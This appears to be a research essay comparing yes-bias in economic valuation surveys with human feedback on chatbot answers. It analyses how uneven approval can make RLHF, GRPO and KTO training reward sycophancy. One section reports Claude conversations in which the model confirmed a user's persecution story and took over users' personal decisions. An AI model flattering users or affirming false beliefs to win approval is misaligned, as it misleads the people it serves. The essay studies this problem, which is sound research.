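Economists often check a valuation survey by testing whether people will pay more for a larger project. The standard form seemed to pass this test better than the new one. At the two lowest prices, its share of yes answers rose from 56% for one site to 74% for 21 sites, while the new form's share rose only from 60% to 68%. But someone who refuses to pay $2 for one site probably objects to the project itself, and has little reason to change their mind because it has grown. Cook's explanation is that a worthier cause creates more pressure to say yes, which bears on flattery as well as on mines. If Cook is right, the excess of yes answers depends on what people are judging, so it is a response-dependent yes-bias and not the fixed share in the simple model. The data fit this reading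 but don't establish it, because Cook had no independent measure of who was yea-saying.

Letting people decline to vote, as the NOAA panel had suggested, has had less effect. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995), in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, added a "would-not-vote" option to a questionnaire about the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. The option changed neither the balance of votes for and against nor the estimated values, so people who would have preferred to abstain were not noticeably inflating the yes vote.

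### Other reasons for an excess of yes answers

Acquiescence is only one possible cause of yea-saying, and the survey evidence is compatible with several others.

The simplest explanation for overstatement is that the payment is imaginary, so people don't think about what they would have to give up. Arrow and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffield and Patterson on keeping enough water in two Montana rivers for rare fish. One group said whether they would contribute money, and another had the chance to contribute immediately. More people said they would give than actually gave, but the amounts were similar, so the overstatement lay mainly in the number of people who agreed. Economists have also found overstatement for ordinary goods such as strawberries, so it isn't limited to good causes.

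Another possible explanation is warm glow, the satisfaction of having done something good. In a study by Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. If they were paying for a good feeling, the number of birds would hardly matter. Arrow and colleagues took the criticism seriously, but noted that the survey had described the two numbers as "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" of all the birds, which respondents might reasonably have treated as much the same. Unlike acquiescence, warm glow can also inflate answers when people name their own figure instead of answering yes or no.

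The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves (2011) reject the idea that imaginary payment explains the excess. Their paper, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, divides survey questions into consequential ones, where people think their answer might affect a decision they care about, and inconsequential ones, where it can't. Economic theory makes no prediction about answers to inconsequential questions, because every answer serves the respondent equally well. It predicts that people will answer consequential questions in whatever way serves their interests.

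When everyone must pay a tax if a programme passes, it is in respondents' interest to answer honestly. A yes can only make the programme more likely at the stated price, which is good for people who value it above that price and bad for everyone else. With voluntary donations, a yes in the survey makes a fundraising campaign more likely, but the respondent can decide later whether to give. People who like the cause therefore have reason to say yes and then leave the giving to others. By this reasoning, the survey overstates what the cause is worth to them and the donations understate it, so the gap between the two does not measure a bias in the survey. These incentives explain the Montana result as well as careless answering does.

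Carson and Groves also point to evidence that people answer consequential questions well. In a large 1996 comparison, values from contingent valuation were closely related to values economists had inferred from behaviour, such as what people pay for houses. The contingent valuation figures were, if anything, slightly lower. Survey results also came close to the actual vote in the few cases where researchers could compare them with a real referendum on the same question.

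This is the strongest evidence against a large general yes-bias in valuation, but it has limits. Values can be inferred from behaviour only for things that people use or buy, and people probably have a clearer idea of what those are worth to them than of what an obscure bird is worth. A real ballot is also a yes/no question, and Arrow and colleagues noted that most of the wording effects found in surveys occur in real referendums too. Agreement between a survey and a ballot could therefore mean that both contain the same bias. A ballot also tests only one price, usually a moderate one, while yea-saying distorts answers most at prices that no government would put to a vote.

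The red knot survey is a difficult case for Carson and Groves. It used a compulsory tax and a referendum, and it encouraged respondents to believe their answers mattered, yet nearly a quarter voted yes at $10,000. Carson and Groves could reply that the incentive to be honest depends on believing the price. A person who expects to pay $100 has good reason to vote yes at $10,000, and many respondents expected to pay less than the survey said. But most people shown the highest prices said they believed them.

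### How well the remedies worked

Economists have tried to correct the excess of yes answers both before and after people respond, and the most successful correction comes after. Researchers ask people who say yes how certain they are that they would really pay, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and count the uncertain ones as no. Caudill and colleagues review studies that compared the corrected answers with real payments. Blumenschein and colleagues repeatedly found that the two matched when only people who were "definitely sure" counted as a yes.

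It is hard to decide how certain a respondent must be for a yes to count. On the ten-point scale, the cut-off that best matched real payments was 10 in one study, 8 in another and 7 in two more. When Johannesson and colleagues counted only the people who were "absolutely sure", their result was below the real figure. Researchers found these cut-offs by comparing answers with payments, which is impossible in most valuation surveys because they are about things for which no payments exist. Parsons and Myers avoided a cut-off by weighting each answer by its certainty. This reduced the yes share at $10,000 from 23% to 15% and the average from $2,254 to $1,030, which was still far more than they found credible.

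The certainty question also helps identify doubtful yes-sayers. In the Michigan wetlands survey, Caudill and colleagues compared the two groups in their model with respondents' own certainty ratings. Respondents who rated their certainty 7 or more tended to fall into the wealthier, more committed group. The two different methods thus identified some of the same people, although neither could be checked against real payments.

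Researchers can use a script to warn respondents before they answer. In the best-known version, which economists call cheap talk, researchers explain that people often say yes to imaginary payments they would not make, and ask respondents to answer as if the payment were real. Cummings and Taylor found in 1999 that such a script removed the gap between imaginary and real payments. Caudill and colleagues report that later results were inconsistent. At a trading-card show, a script worked on ordinary collectors but not on dealers, who knew the value of the cards. In another experiment, it worked only at high prices. A short script had no effect in a third experiment, and in a fourth, certainty ratings worked but the script did not.

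The pattern among card traders suggests that a warning mainly affects people who are unsure of their answer, which would fit the survey evidence that people say yes when they don't know. Carson and Groves offer a less favourable explanation. A respondent who reads that other people say yes and then don't pay may conclude that the product disappointed those people, or that others will dodge their share of the cost, and either thought can turn an honest yes into a no. Because researchers expect the warning to lower the estimate, they may count any drop as a success. Carson and Groves object less to a milder warning that only asks people to check that they could afford the payment, though they note that it also draws attention to the cost and away from the benefits.

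Economists' own theory implies that the remedy is to make the answer consequential. Respondents are told that officials will use the results and that nobody could avoid paying if the programme went ahead. Whitehead and colleagues describe a consensus that a single yes/no vote under these conditions is the "gold standard" for valuation surveys, supported by an experiment by Carson, Groves and John List. Even under these conditions, some surveys have found a "fat tail", meaning that many respondents still say yes at very high prices. When Herriges and colleagues studied the effect of consequences in a survey about cleaner lakes in Iowa, 34.5% of respondents accepted the highest price, $600. Parsons and Myers suspect from such cases that a lack of consequences is not the main cause of the tail, but they call for more research before drawing a firm conclusion.

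## Do people say yes too readily when they judge a single AI answer?

The clearest test for a yes-bias in feedback would be a reverse-keyed experiment that asks one random group of raters whether chatbot answers are accurate and another whether the same answers are inaccurate. No known experiment has done this with human ratings of AI answers, though one may exist. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested the models rather than human raters.

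Older studies of machine-written text can't easily fill the gap, because many don't report the questions they put to human raters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites two reviews in which only 35% and 16% of papers reported them. The 16% figure comes from *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020), which warned that the wording of questions could bias ratings. Research on sycophancy long had a similar gap. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the ways researchers measure sycophancy and found no study that explicitly measured how people perceive sycophantic answers.

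Researchers would also need to prepare feedback datasets before checking them for a yes-bias. Ghafouri and colleagues list what different consistency checks require, including repeating the same item in several sessions and presenting equivalent items in different words. Adding items with opposite wordings would be a small addition to these requirements. Until somebody collects such data, the evidence comes from studies that measured approval, or the acceptance of errors, using questions worded in only one direction.

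### Higher ratings for taking the user's side

The strongest of these studies are three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either sided with that person or agreed with the forum users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The experimenters had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

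Everyone then rated the quality of the response from 1 to 7. Replies that took the person's side scored about 9% to 15% higher. In the live conversations, the difference was 0.46 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. People also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the agreeing chatbot again.

Acquiescence can't explain the preference for agreement in these experiments. The participants rated quality on a scale, so they had no statement to agree with. Each person got a reply chosen at random, so a general habit of approving would have raised both averages by about the same amount.

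Deference to the chatbot may also play a part. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. Many may have sincerely believed the agreeing chatbot's advice was good by the time they judged its quality. Participants often described this chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and they had nowhere to look up the truth about their own quarrel.

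The preference doesn't seem to require a real personal stake. The estimated differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined disputes, no smaller than when people discussed their own conflicts, although the settings differed too much for a close comparison. The preference also doesn't depend on trust in machines. In the second experiment, the half of participants who believed a human had written the reply rated the same texts 0.64 points higher than those who believed an AI had, and sycophancy influenced both groups' judgements of the dispute about equally.

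The main weakness is that the experiments compared supportive replies only with replies that told people they had behaved badly. There was no neutral version, so the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for support. A neutral version would have been hard to write, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

Quality ratings also differ from thumbs-up clicks, but they can be roughly converted. The live experiment's figures imply an average rating of about 5.1 for the critical chatbot and 5.6 for the agreeing one, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, and everyone who gave a 5 or more had clicked thumbs-up, about 67% would have approved of the critical chatbot and 78% of the agreeing one. So a preference that looks modest on a seven-point scale could shift the share of thumbs-up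 by about 11 percentage points. This assumes that everyone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, just as everyone in the experiment had to give a rating.

### Thumbs in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers worked mainly at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They used a language model to sort the interactions so that no researcher had to read private chats.

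They were looking for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation might leave the user with false beliefs, let Claude make the user's moral judgements, or let it take over decisions that depend on the user's values. This overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same. In some conversations, Claude supported a user's elaborate story of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", which is plainly sycophantic. In others, it wrote messages for users to send to a romantic interest, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait. A user may welcome that help without being flattered.

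For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than rated conversations in general. The pattern was similar across topics, so it doesn't arise simply because people give more thumbs up when they talk about relationships than when they ask about code.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs up was again above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements. Users in the latter conversations often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me", which helps explain the low ratings.

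This contrast fits deference better than acquiescence. People who approve of everything would have approved in both cases, but a user who has come to believe a false claim has no reason to rate the answer poorly, while one who regrets sending a message does. However, expressed regret was one of the signs the classifier used to detect harm, so it was bound to select unhappy users in the second case.

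The study is closer to real training data than the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but it provides weaker evidence about causes because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who want a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may also click thumbs-up more readily. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so users may have been approving of something other than the part that worried the researchers.

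### How honest clicks can look biased

Feedback clicks are voluntary, unlike most survey answers, so any yes-bias in them is hard to see. Few users click at all, as Meta's heart reactions showed, and those who do are often responding to a reply that has just judged their own opinion, plan or essay.

Suppose that a share p of users are satisfied with a reply. A share u of the satisfied users click thumbs-up, a share d of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, and nobody clicks dishonestly. Then

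share of thumbs up among all clicks = p × u / (p × u + (1 − p) × d).

The result equals p only if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click. The table shows what happens with 1,000 users, 700 of them satisfied.

| Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| 3% | 1% | 21 | 3 | 88% |
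| 1% | 5% | 7 | 15 | 32% |

Everyone in the table was sincere, so the surplus of yeses in the second row and the shortage in the third come entirely from who chose to click, even though they look like a strong yes-bias and a strong no-bias.

Self-selection can also hide a real yes-bias. Suppose that 100 of the 300 dissatisfied users say yes whenever somebody asks them. A compulsory question would find 80% approval instead of 70%. With a voluntary button, those 100 people might not click at all. At the click rates in the third row, the company would then see 7 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, and would conclude that its users were hard to please.

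The effect matters most for sycophancy when it differs between kinds of reply. For example, a flattering reply and a correction might each satisfy 70% of their readers, with 1% of the dissatisfied readers of each clicking thumbs-down. If 3% of satisfied readers click thumbs-up after flattery but only 1% do after a correction, the flattering reply gets 88% thumbs up and the correction 70%. This would look exactly like a yes-bias that varies with the reply, although readers valued the two replies equally. Part of the surplus in the Claude data could have arisen this way.

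The mix of people who click can also change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that the share of worrying conversations in the feedback data rose during the year, but they could not determine why. One of their suggestions is that better models make fewer plain mistakes. Users would then have less reason to click to report a failure, and emotional conversations would make up more of the remaining feedback. A company comparing thumbs from two model versions could mistake such a shift for a change in the quality of the answers.

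### Accepting what a machine suggests

Paid raters can't skip the question, which removes this difficulty. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring deference. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with text such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, without using an AI, and planted errors of the kinds that language models had made in an earlier project.

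People accepted wrong figures more often when the mistake was harder to see. They accepted 18% of figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and about 23% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They accepted 69% when they needed to understand the counting rules to notice the error, even though a summary of those rules appeared on every screen.

Workers seem to have judged the AI's suggestions by whether the figures looked right. They mostly rejected the errors they could easily check and accepted those they couldn't, which looks like deference. But in another table, just 21% accepted the figure for the company BlackBerry, which was correct, though only someone who knew the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity could tell. Neither a habit of saying yes nor a general trust in the AI would lead most workers to reject a correct suggestion.

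However, among the workers who had answered questions about their attitude to AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable attitude accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A habit of agreeing might also produce this link between attitude and accepting wrong figures, because someone who readily agrees with favourable statements about AI may also readily answer "correct". Only a questionnaire that balanced favourable and unfavourable statements would rule that out.

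The effort of rejecting a figure had a smaller effect. Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures, whether wrong or right, than workers who only had to tick a box. In surveys too, people learn to avoid answers that lead to more work. This kind of yes comes from the design of the form, since workers would presumably have rejected more figures if accepting one had required the extra typing. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, and neither did showing three correct or three wrong figures at the start.

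Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions. Some workers would surely have made the same mistakes on their own, so the 69% measures how often people accept a difficult error, and the suggestion may account for only part of it.

### A clearer lean towards yes

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, report a result that looks more like the survey results. To validate a dataset of factual claims, they collected 2,400 yes/no judgements of whether a claim was accurate from participants who could not look anything up. Half the judgements concerned true claims, so a perfect rater would have said yes 1,200 times. The participants said yes 1,505 times, or 63%. At least 305 of those answers must have been for false claims, and the number was higher because participants also rejected some true ones.

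Many of the claims were sentences that an AI had reworded, for example to sound emotional or to appeal to an authority. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. The excess of yes answers therefore depended at least partly on how the claims were worded. However, none of the versions flattered the reader, and all were single statements, much shorter and simpler than a typical chatbot answer.

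In the original wording, people who knew little about a topic accepted 52% of the false claims, about the rate expected from guessing. People who considered themselves familiar with the topic accepted 66% and were more confident in their answers. If people had been saying yes because they didn't know, the excess should have been largest on unfamiliar topics. A false claim about a well-known musician may sound right to someone who half remembers the facts. That would be a sincere mistake, closer to deference than to acquiescence, but the two can't be told apart without opposite wordings. The result is also a reason not to assume that raters who consider themselves familiar with a subject will be harder to mislead.

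### Trainers who praised failing agents

People gave machines too much positive feedback well before chatbots. In the 2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people training a simulated robot to bake a cake rewarded its actions more than they punished them. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone later developed TAMER, a method for training software agents with human feedback. According to *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), TAMER trainers also gave more positive than negative feedback. The surplus grew as the agent improved, so some of it was deserved. But 17% of people judging an agent that played the video game Tetris terribly kept giving it positive feedback.

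Too much praise can stop an agent from finishing its task. Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to walk to a door, but the robot can also walk in a circle of four steps. The trainer gives a point for each of three steps, because they seem to go in a sensible direction, and takes a point away for the fourth, so each lap earns two points. If reaching the door earns ten points and ends the session, six laps are worth more than the door, and a robot that maximises its total reward will keep circling for as long as the trainer keeps scoring the steps this way.

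A chatbot that receives one score for each reply can't collect points in this way, although one that learned from thumbs throughout a long conversation might learn to prolong it. The trainers' motives may apply more directly to people who rate chatbots. Nobody had asked the trainers a question they could say yes to, they could see how badly the Tetris game was going, and the agent expressed no opinion of them. Encouragement is therefore a more likely explanation for their positive feedback than any of the three reasons for an undeserved yes. People who give a chatbot a thumbs-up as thanks at the end of a conversation may be doing something similar.

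## When does a yes-bias turn into a reward for flattery?

A yes-bias can favor flattery over corrections only if it is stronger for some responses than for others. The formula for yea-sayers in price surveys also works for labels on AI answers, and can be used to calculate how much the bias must vary to reward flattery.

### The same bias for every answer

Let q be the share of careful raters who would approve of an answer, and let a be the chance that a rater says yes regardless. Then

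approval = a + (1 − a) × q.

Every deserved yes stays a yes, and a fraction *a* of the deserved noes turns into yeses. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) derived a more general formula that also allows for undeserved noes and for error rates that differ between items. The formula does not depend on why a rater gave an undeserved yes, so *a* can include deference and a preference for agreement as well as acquiescence.

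Suppose a user believes something false, and 70% of careful raters would approve of a reply that corrects the belief, while 50% would approve of one that agrees with it, perhaps because it is friendly and otherwise informative. If the yes-bias a is 0.2 for both replies, approval rises to 76% for the correction and 60% for the reply that agrees. The correction still leads, but by 16 points instead of 20. A uniform yes-bias multiplies the approval gap between two replies by 1 − a and leaves their order unchanged.

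Developers usually reward a model for answers that score well and penalise it for drifting away from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a different paper from the one on in-context updating, use the known solution to this trade-off:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the weights still need rescaling to add up to 1. β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In this example, the reward is the approval rate, the model starts by giving each of the two answers half the time, and β is 10. Without bias, the correction gets a weight of exp(7) and the agreeing answer exp(5), a ratio of about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model agrees with the false belief about 12% of the time. The table compares this with two kinds of yes-bias.

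| | No bias | Uniform yes-bias | Response-dependent yes-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| a for the correction | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| a for the agreeing answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Approval of the correction | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Approval of the agreeing answer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Share of agreeing answers after training | 12% | 17% | 55% |

Training with the uniform bias still makes the model much less sycophantic than it was at the start, though accurate labels would reduce sycophancy more. The bias has exactly the same effect as lowering β from 10 to 8, so a developer could get the 12% back by raising β to 12.5.

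Because the bias shrinks the gap between the two answers, a developer would need about 40% more labels to tell them apart with the same confidence. When developers add several scores together, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety, a score with smaller gaps also has less influence on the total. If the biased labels were the ones that rewarded accuracy, accuracy would count for less relative to the other goals.

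A yes-bias can vary between prompts and still cancel out if it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, because answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt. If raters approve of everything a chatbot writes about tax law, none of its answers about tax law gains an advantage. People in surveys say yes more when they don't know the subject, but the same tendency in raters distorts this kind of training only if some answers to a prompt are harder to judge than others.

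### When the order flips

In the last column of the table, raters say yes to a tenth of the corrections that deserve a no and to half of the agreeing answers that deserve a no. The agreeing answer's approval rate is therefore 2 points higher than the correction's, so training makes the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. A reward model trained on yes/no labels would normally produce log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rather than the approval rate p. Log-odds rank the two answers the same way as approval rates in all three cases. The correction leads by 0.85 without bias and by 0.75 with the uniform bias, and the agreeing answer leads by 0.10 in the last column.

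The share of noes is (1 − a) × (1 − q), so the agreeing answer ranks above the correction when its share of noes is smaller. In the example, if a is 0.1 for the correction, it must exceed 0.46 for the agreeing answer. That is far above the averages in opinion surveys, where gaps of about 5 to 15 points between opposite wordings correspond to values of a between 0.05 and 0.15. If a were 0.05 for the correction and 0.15 for the agreeing answer, the correction would still get clearly fewer noes, and the trained model would agree about 20% of the time.

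A yes-bias as large as those found in surveys can reverse the ranking of two answers only when they are nearly tied. For example, if careful approval were 70% for the correction and 65% for the agreeing answer, and a were 0.05 for the correction, a value of 0.19 for the agreeing answer would reverse the ranking.

Differences can be larger when raters can't check what they read. A careful rater would never approve a wrong emissions figure, so the acceptance rate in the study by Beck and colleagues is *a* itself. It was 0.18 for simple slips and 0.69 for the hardest errors. None of the wrong figures was flattering, but the results show that the rate of undeserved approval can differ by about 0.5 from one answer to another.

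An uneven bias can also favour corrections. A correction often contains an unfamiliar explanation, while the agreeing answer repeats something the rater has heard before. If people say yes when in doubt, the correction might get more of the undeserved yeses. If we swap the two values in the table, so that a is 0.5 for the correction and 0.1 for the agreeing answer, the approval rates are 85% and 55%, and the trained model agrees only about 5% of the time.

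The ranking of answers can stay the same even when raters make more errors on some answers than on others. Menon and colleagues prove this for a broad class of errors, in which the chance of an error depends on how good the item is and is highest where careful raters would be evenly split, with a further condition on how undeserved yeses and noes compare. Flattery can fall outside that class because raters then react to something other than quality. One of two equally good answers may get more undeserved yeses only because it takes the user's side.

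### What experiments with faulty rewards show

Researchers have studied faulty yes/no rewards mainly in programming, where they can run a program to find out whether it really works. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours those with a higher reward than the group's average. They found that the direction of learning depends on a single number:

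J = chance of a yes for a good answer − chance of a yes for a bad answer.

If J is positive, training eliminates the bad answers, and errors in the rewards only slow it down. If J is negative, bad answers replace the good ones. If J is zero, training favors neither. Rad and colleagues checked this by deliberately corrupting the rewards used to train a small model to write Python programs. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

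If the correction counts as good and the agreeing answer as bad, J is 0.20 without bias, 0.16 with the uniform bias and −0.02 with the response-dependent bias. In their basic calculation, even a J of −0.02 would eventually produce a model that always agrees. That calculation leaves out the penalty for drifting away from the original model. In the table, this penalty holds the share of agreeing answers at 55%.

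*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reaches a less optimistic conclusion, that errors that slow learning down also make training settle at a worse end point. The uniform bias in the example has this effect on a small scale, since training stops at 17% agreement instead of 12%.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested how random reward errors affect a model with 8 billion parameters trained on short programming problems. The researchers randomly flipped all the test results for a problem, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. When they did this 20% of the time, the model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89% it reached with clean rewards, although the loss could be almost 3 points given the margin of error. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially.

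Plesner and colleagues also let language models judge the programs without running them. The best score fell from 90% with real tests to 87% with a larger judge and 70% with a smaller one. The cause of the drop is uncertain, because the two judges differed both in how often they erred and in which programs they misjudged, and each comparison rests on one training run. But the drop is consistent with the idea that systematic errors do more harm than random ones. The random flips went in both directions and did not depend on the program's content, so they model careless clicking better than a yes-bias.

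### Learning directly from thumbs

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a way to train a chatbot on yes/no labels without a reward model. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Each labelled answer counts separately, so KTO does not need two answers to the same prompt.

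For each answer, KTO computes r = log(new probability / old probability), which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

- for a yes: λ_D × [1 − σ(κ(r − z))]
- for a no: λ_U × [1 − σ(κ(z − r))]

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model, and κ sets how quickly the effect of a label levels off. (κ is called β in the original paper, but it is different from the β used above.) The weights λ_D and λ_U determine how much a yes ("desirable") and a no ("undesirable") count. A yes raises the answer's probability, and a no lowers it.

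If a share p of the labels on an answer are yeses, the two pushes combine to something proportional to λ_D × p − λ_U × (1 − p). KTO therefore pushes an answer up only if

p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

This threshold is the same for every answer, and with equal weights it is 50%, so the level of approval now matters as well as the gap. With careful labels, the agreeing answer in the example has 50% approval and gets no push. The uniform bias raises its approval to 60%, so KTO pushes it up. The correction gets a stronger push, but both answers can become more likely while unlabelled answers become less likely.

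Changing the weights can fix this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that all the yes labels together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as all the no labels. If both answers have the same number of labels and the yeses and noes have equal total weight, the threshold equals the overall share of yeses, which is 68% with the uniform bias. KTO then makes the correction (76% yeses) more likely and the agreeing answer (60%) less likely.

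With the response-dependent bias, the same procedure puts the threshold at 74%. The agreeing answer, at 75%, goes up, and the correction, at 73%, goes down. The developer has balanced the totals but still rewards the wrong answer, because the totals don't show which yeses were undeserved. Correcting for those requires an estimate of a for each kind of answer. Similarly, Menon and colleagues prove that when labels flip equally often in both directions, putting items on the correct side of any threshold other than one half requires knowing how often their labels flip.

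In KTO, a label has almost no effect once the model has moved very far from the reference point on that answer, in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this property lets KTO ignore some mislabelled examples, such as a yes for an answer that the model has already learned to avoid. But at the start of training the model has not moved away from any answer, so an undeserved yes for flattery has its full effect. The same property could also make KTO ignore a deserved no for an answer that training has already made very likely.

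In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched or outperformed a leading comparison-based method on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It still worked after they discarded 90% of the yes examples and adjusted the weights. However, they had made most of the labels from comparisons, counting the preferred answer as a yes and the other as a no. Half of those labels were therefore yeses before any were discarded, whatever the raters' habits, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well KTO works when people click thumbs-up too readily.

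### Which behaviours training amplifies

The worked example has only two answers, but a real model can produce countless different replies to a prompt. Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for this case. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

E_new[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / E_base[e^(βr)].

The left side is the change in the share of agreeing answers. On the right, E_base and Cov_base are the average and covariance over the model's answers before training. The covariance is positive, and training increases agreement, exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than other answers. The highest rewards count most in this average because e^(βr) grows exponentially with r.

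For the response-dependent bias in the table, e^(βr) is about 1,808 for the agreeing answer and 1,480 for the correction. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 328 = 82, and the average is 1,644. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.05, which is the agreeing answer's rise from 50% to 55%. The rule holds for any reward, so it applies to scores learned from thumbs-up/down ratings as well as from comparisons.

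Training can therefore amplify only what the model already does. If the model initially agreed with the false belief 1% of the time, the same biased labels would raise that only to about 1.2%. This partly protects models that consistently get a fact right, and the risk is greatest where a model's answers vary.

The strength of training, β, can also change the result. When β is small, only the average reward of each group of answers matters, but when it is large, a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. Suppose that agreeing answers always get 60% approval, while nine in ten corrections get 50% and the tenth, an unusually good explanation, gets 90%. Corrections average only 54%, so weak training (β = 1) moves a 50/50 model slightly towards agreement, to 51%. At β = 10, training favours the excellent explanations so strongly that agreement drops to about 30%. A few unusually well-liked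 flattering answers could have the opposite effect, so average approval rates are not enough to predict how a strongly trained model will behave.

### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the people who compare answers. For a given prompt, take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and let P be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing one. Their bias statistic is

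B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs.

If a Bradley–Terry reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, B equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting answers. In that case, gentle training will increase sycophancy if B is positive.

B can be negative even if agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, an absurd one, wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is about −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Counting how often raters prefer agreement is therefore not enough. Even the sign of B can mislead if the reward model cannot reproduce the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues also construct an example of this.

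To find out how often reward models favor agreeing with the user, the researchers used prompts in which a user asks a factual question and either adds a mistaken guess ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or objects to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average.

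That is a large share for questions with known answers, but the reward models still favoured the corrections on most prompts. The instructions may have affected the style of the answers as well as their content. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Not every prompt contained a real error. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were also small, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

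A second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so a larger N means stronger pressure towards high rewards. Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by their tilt and then drew new answers from a different model, this time without telling it whether to agree. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on those where it had favoured correction.

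The tilt measurement and the selection of answers both used the same reward model, so some match was expected. But the result shows that a tilt measured on answers written to specification carries over to answers that a model gives unprompted. In a separate comparison, a version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from, but one pair of models is not enough to show that a tilted reward caused the difference.

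This evidence supports the later part of the argument, that a reward that favours agreement leads to more agreement. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel this effect. But all of the evidence concerns rewards learned from comparisons, so it cannot show that a yes-bias caused the tilt towards agreement.

### When the author of the prompt is also the rater

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour an answer that agrees with a mistake. Raters may like answers that seem supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and so prefer the answer that matches it. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds whatever belief the prompt expresses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did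 not test, that training on prompt writers' ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on other people's ratings.

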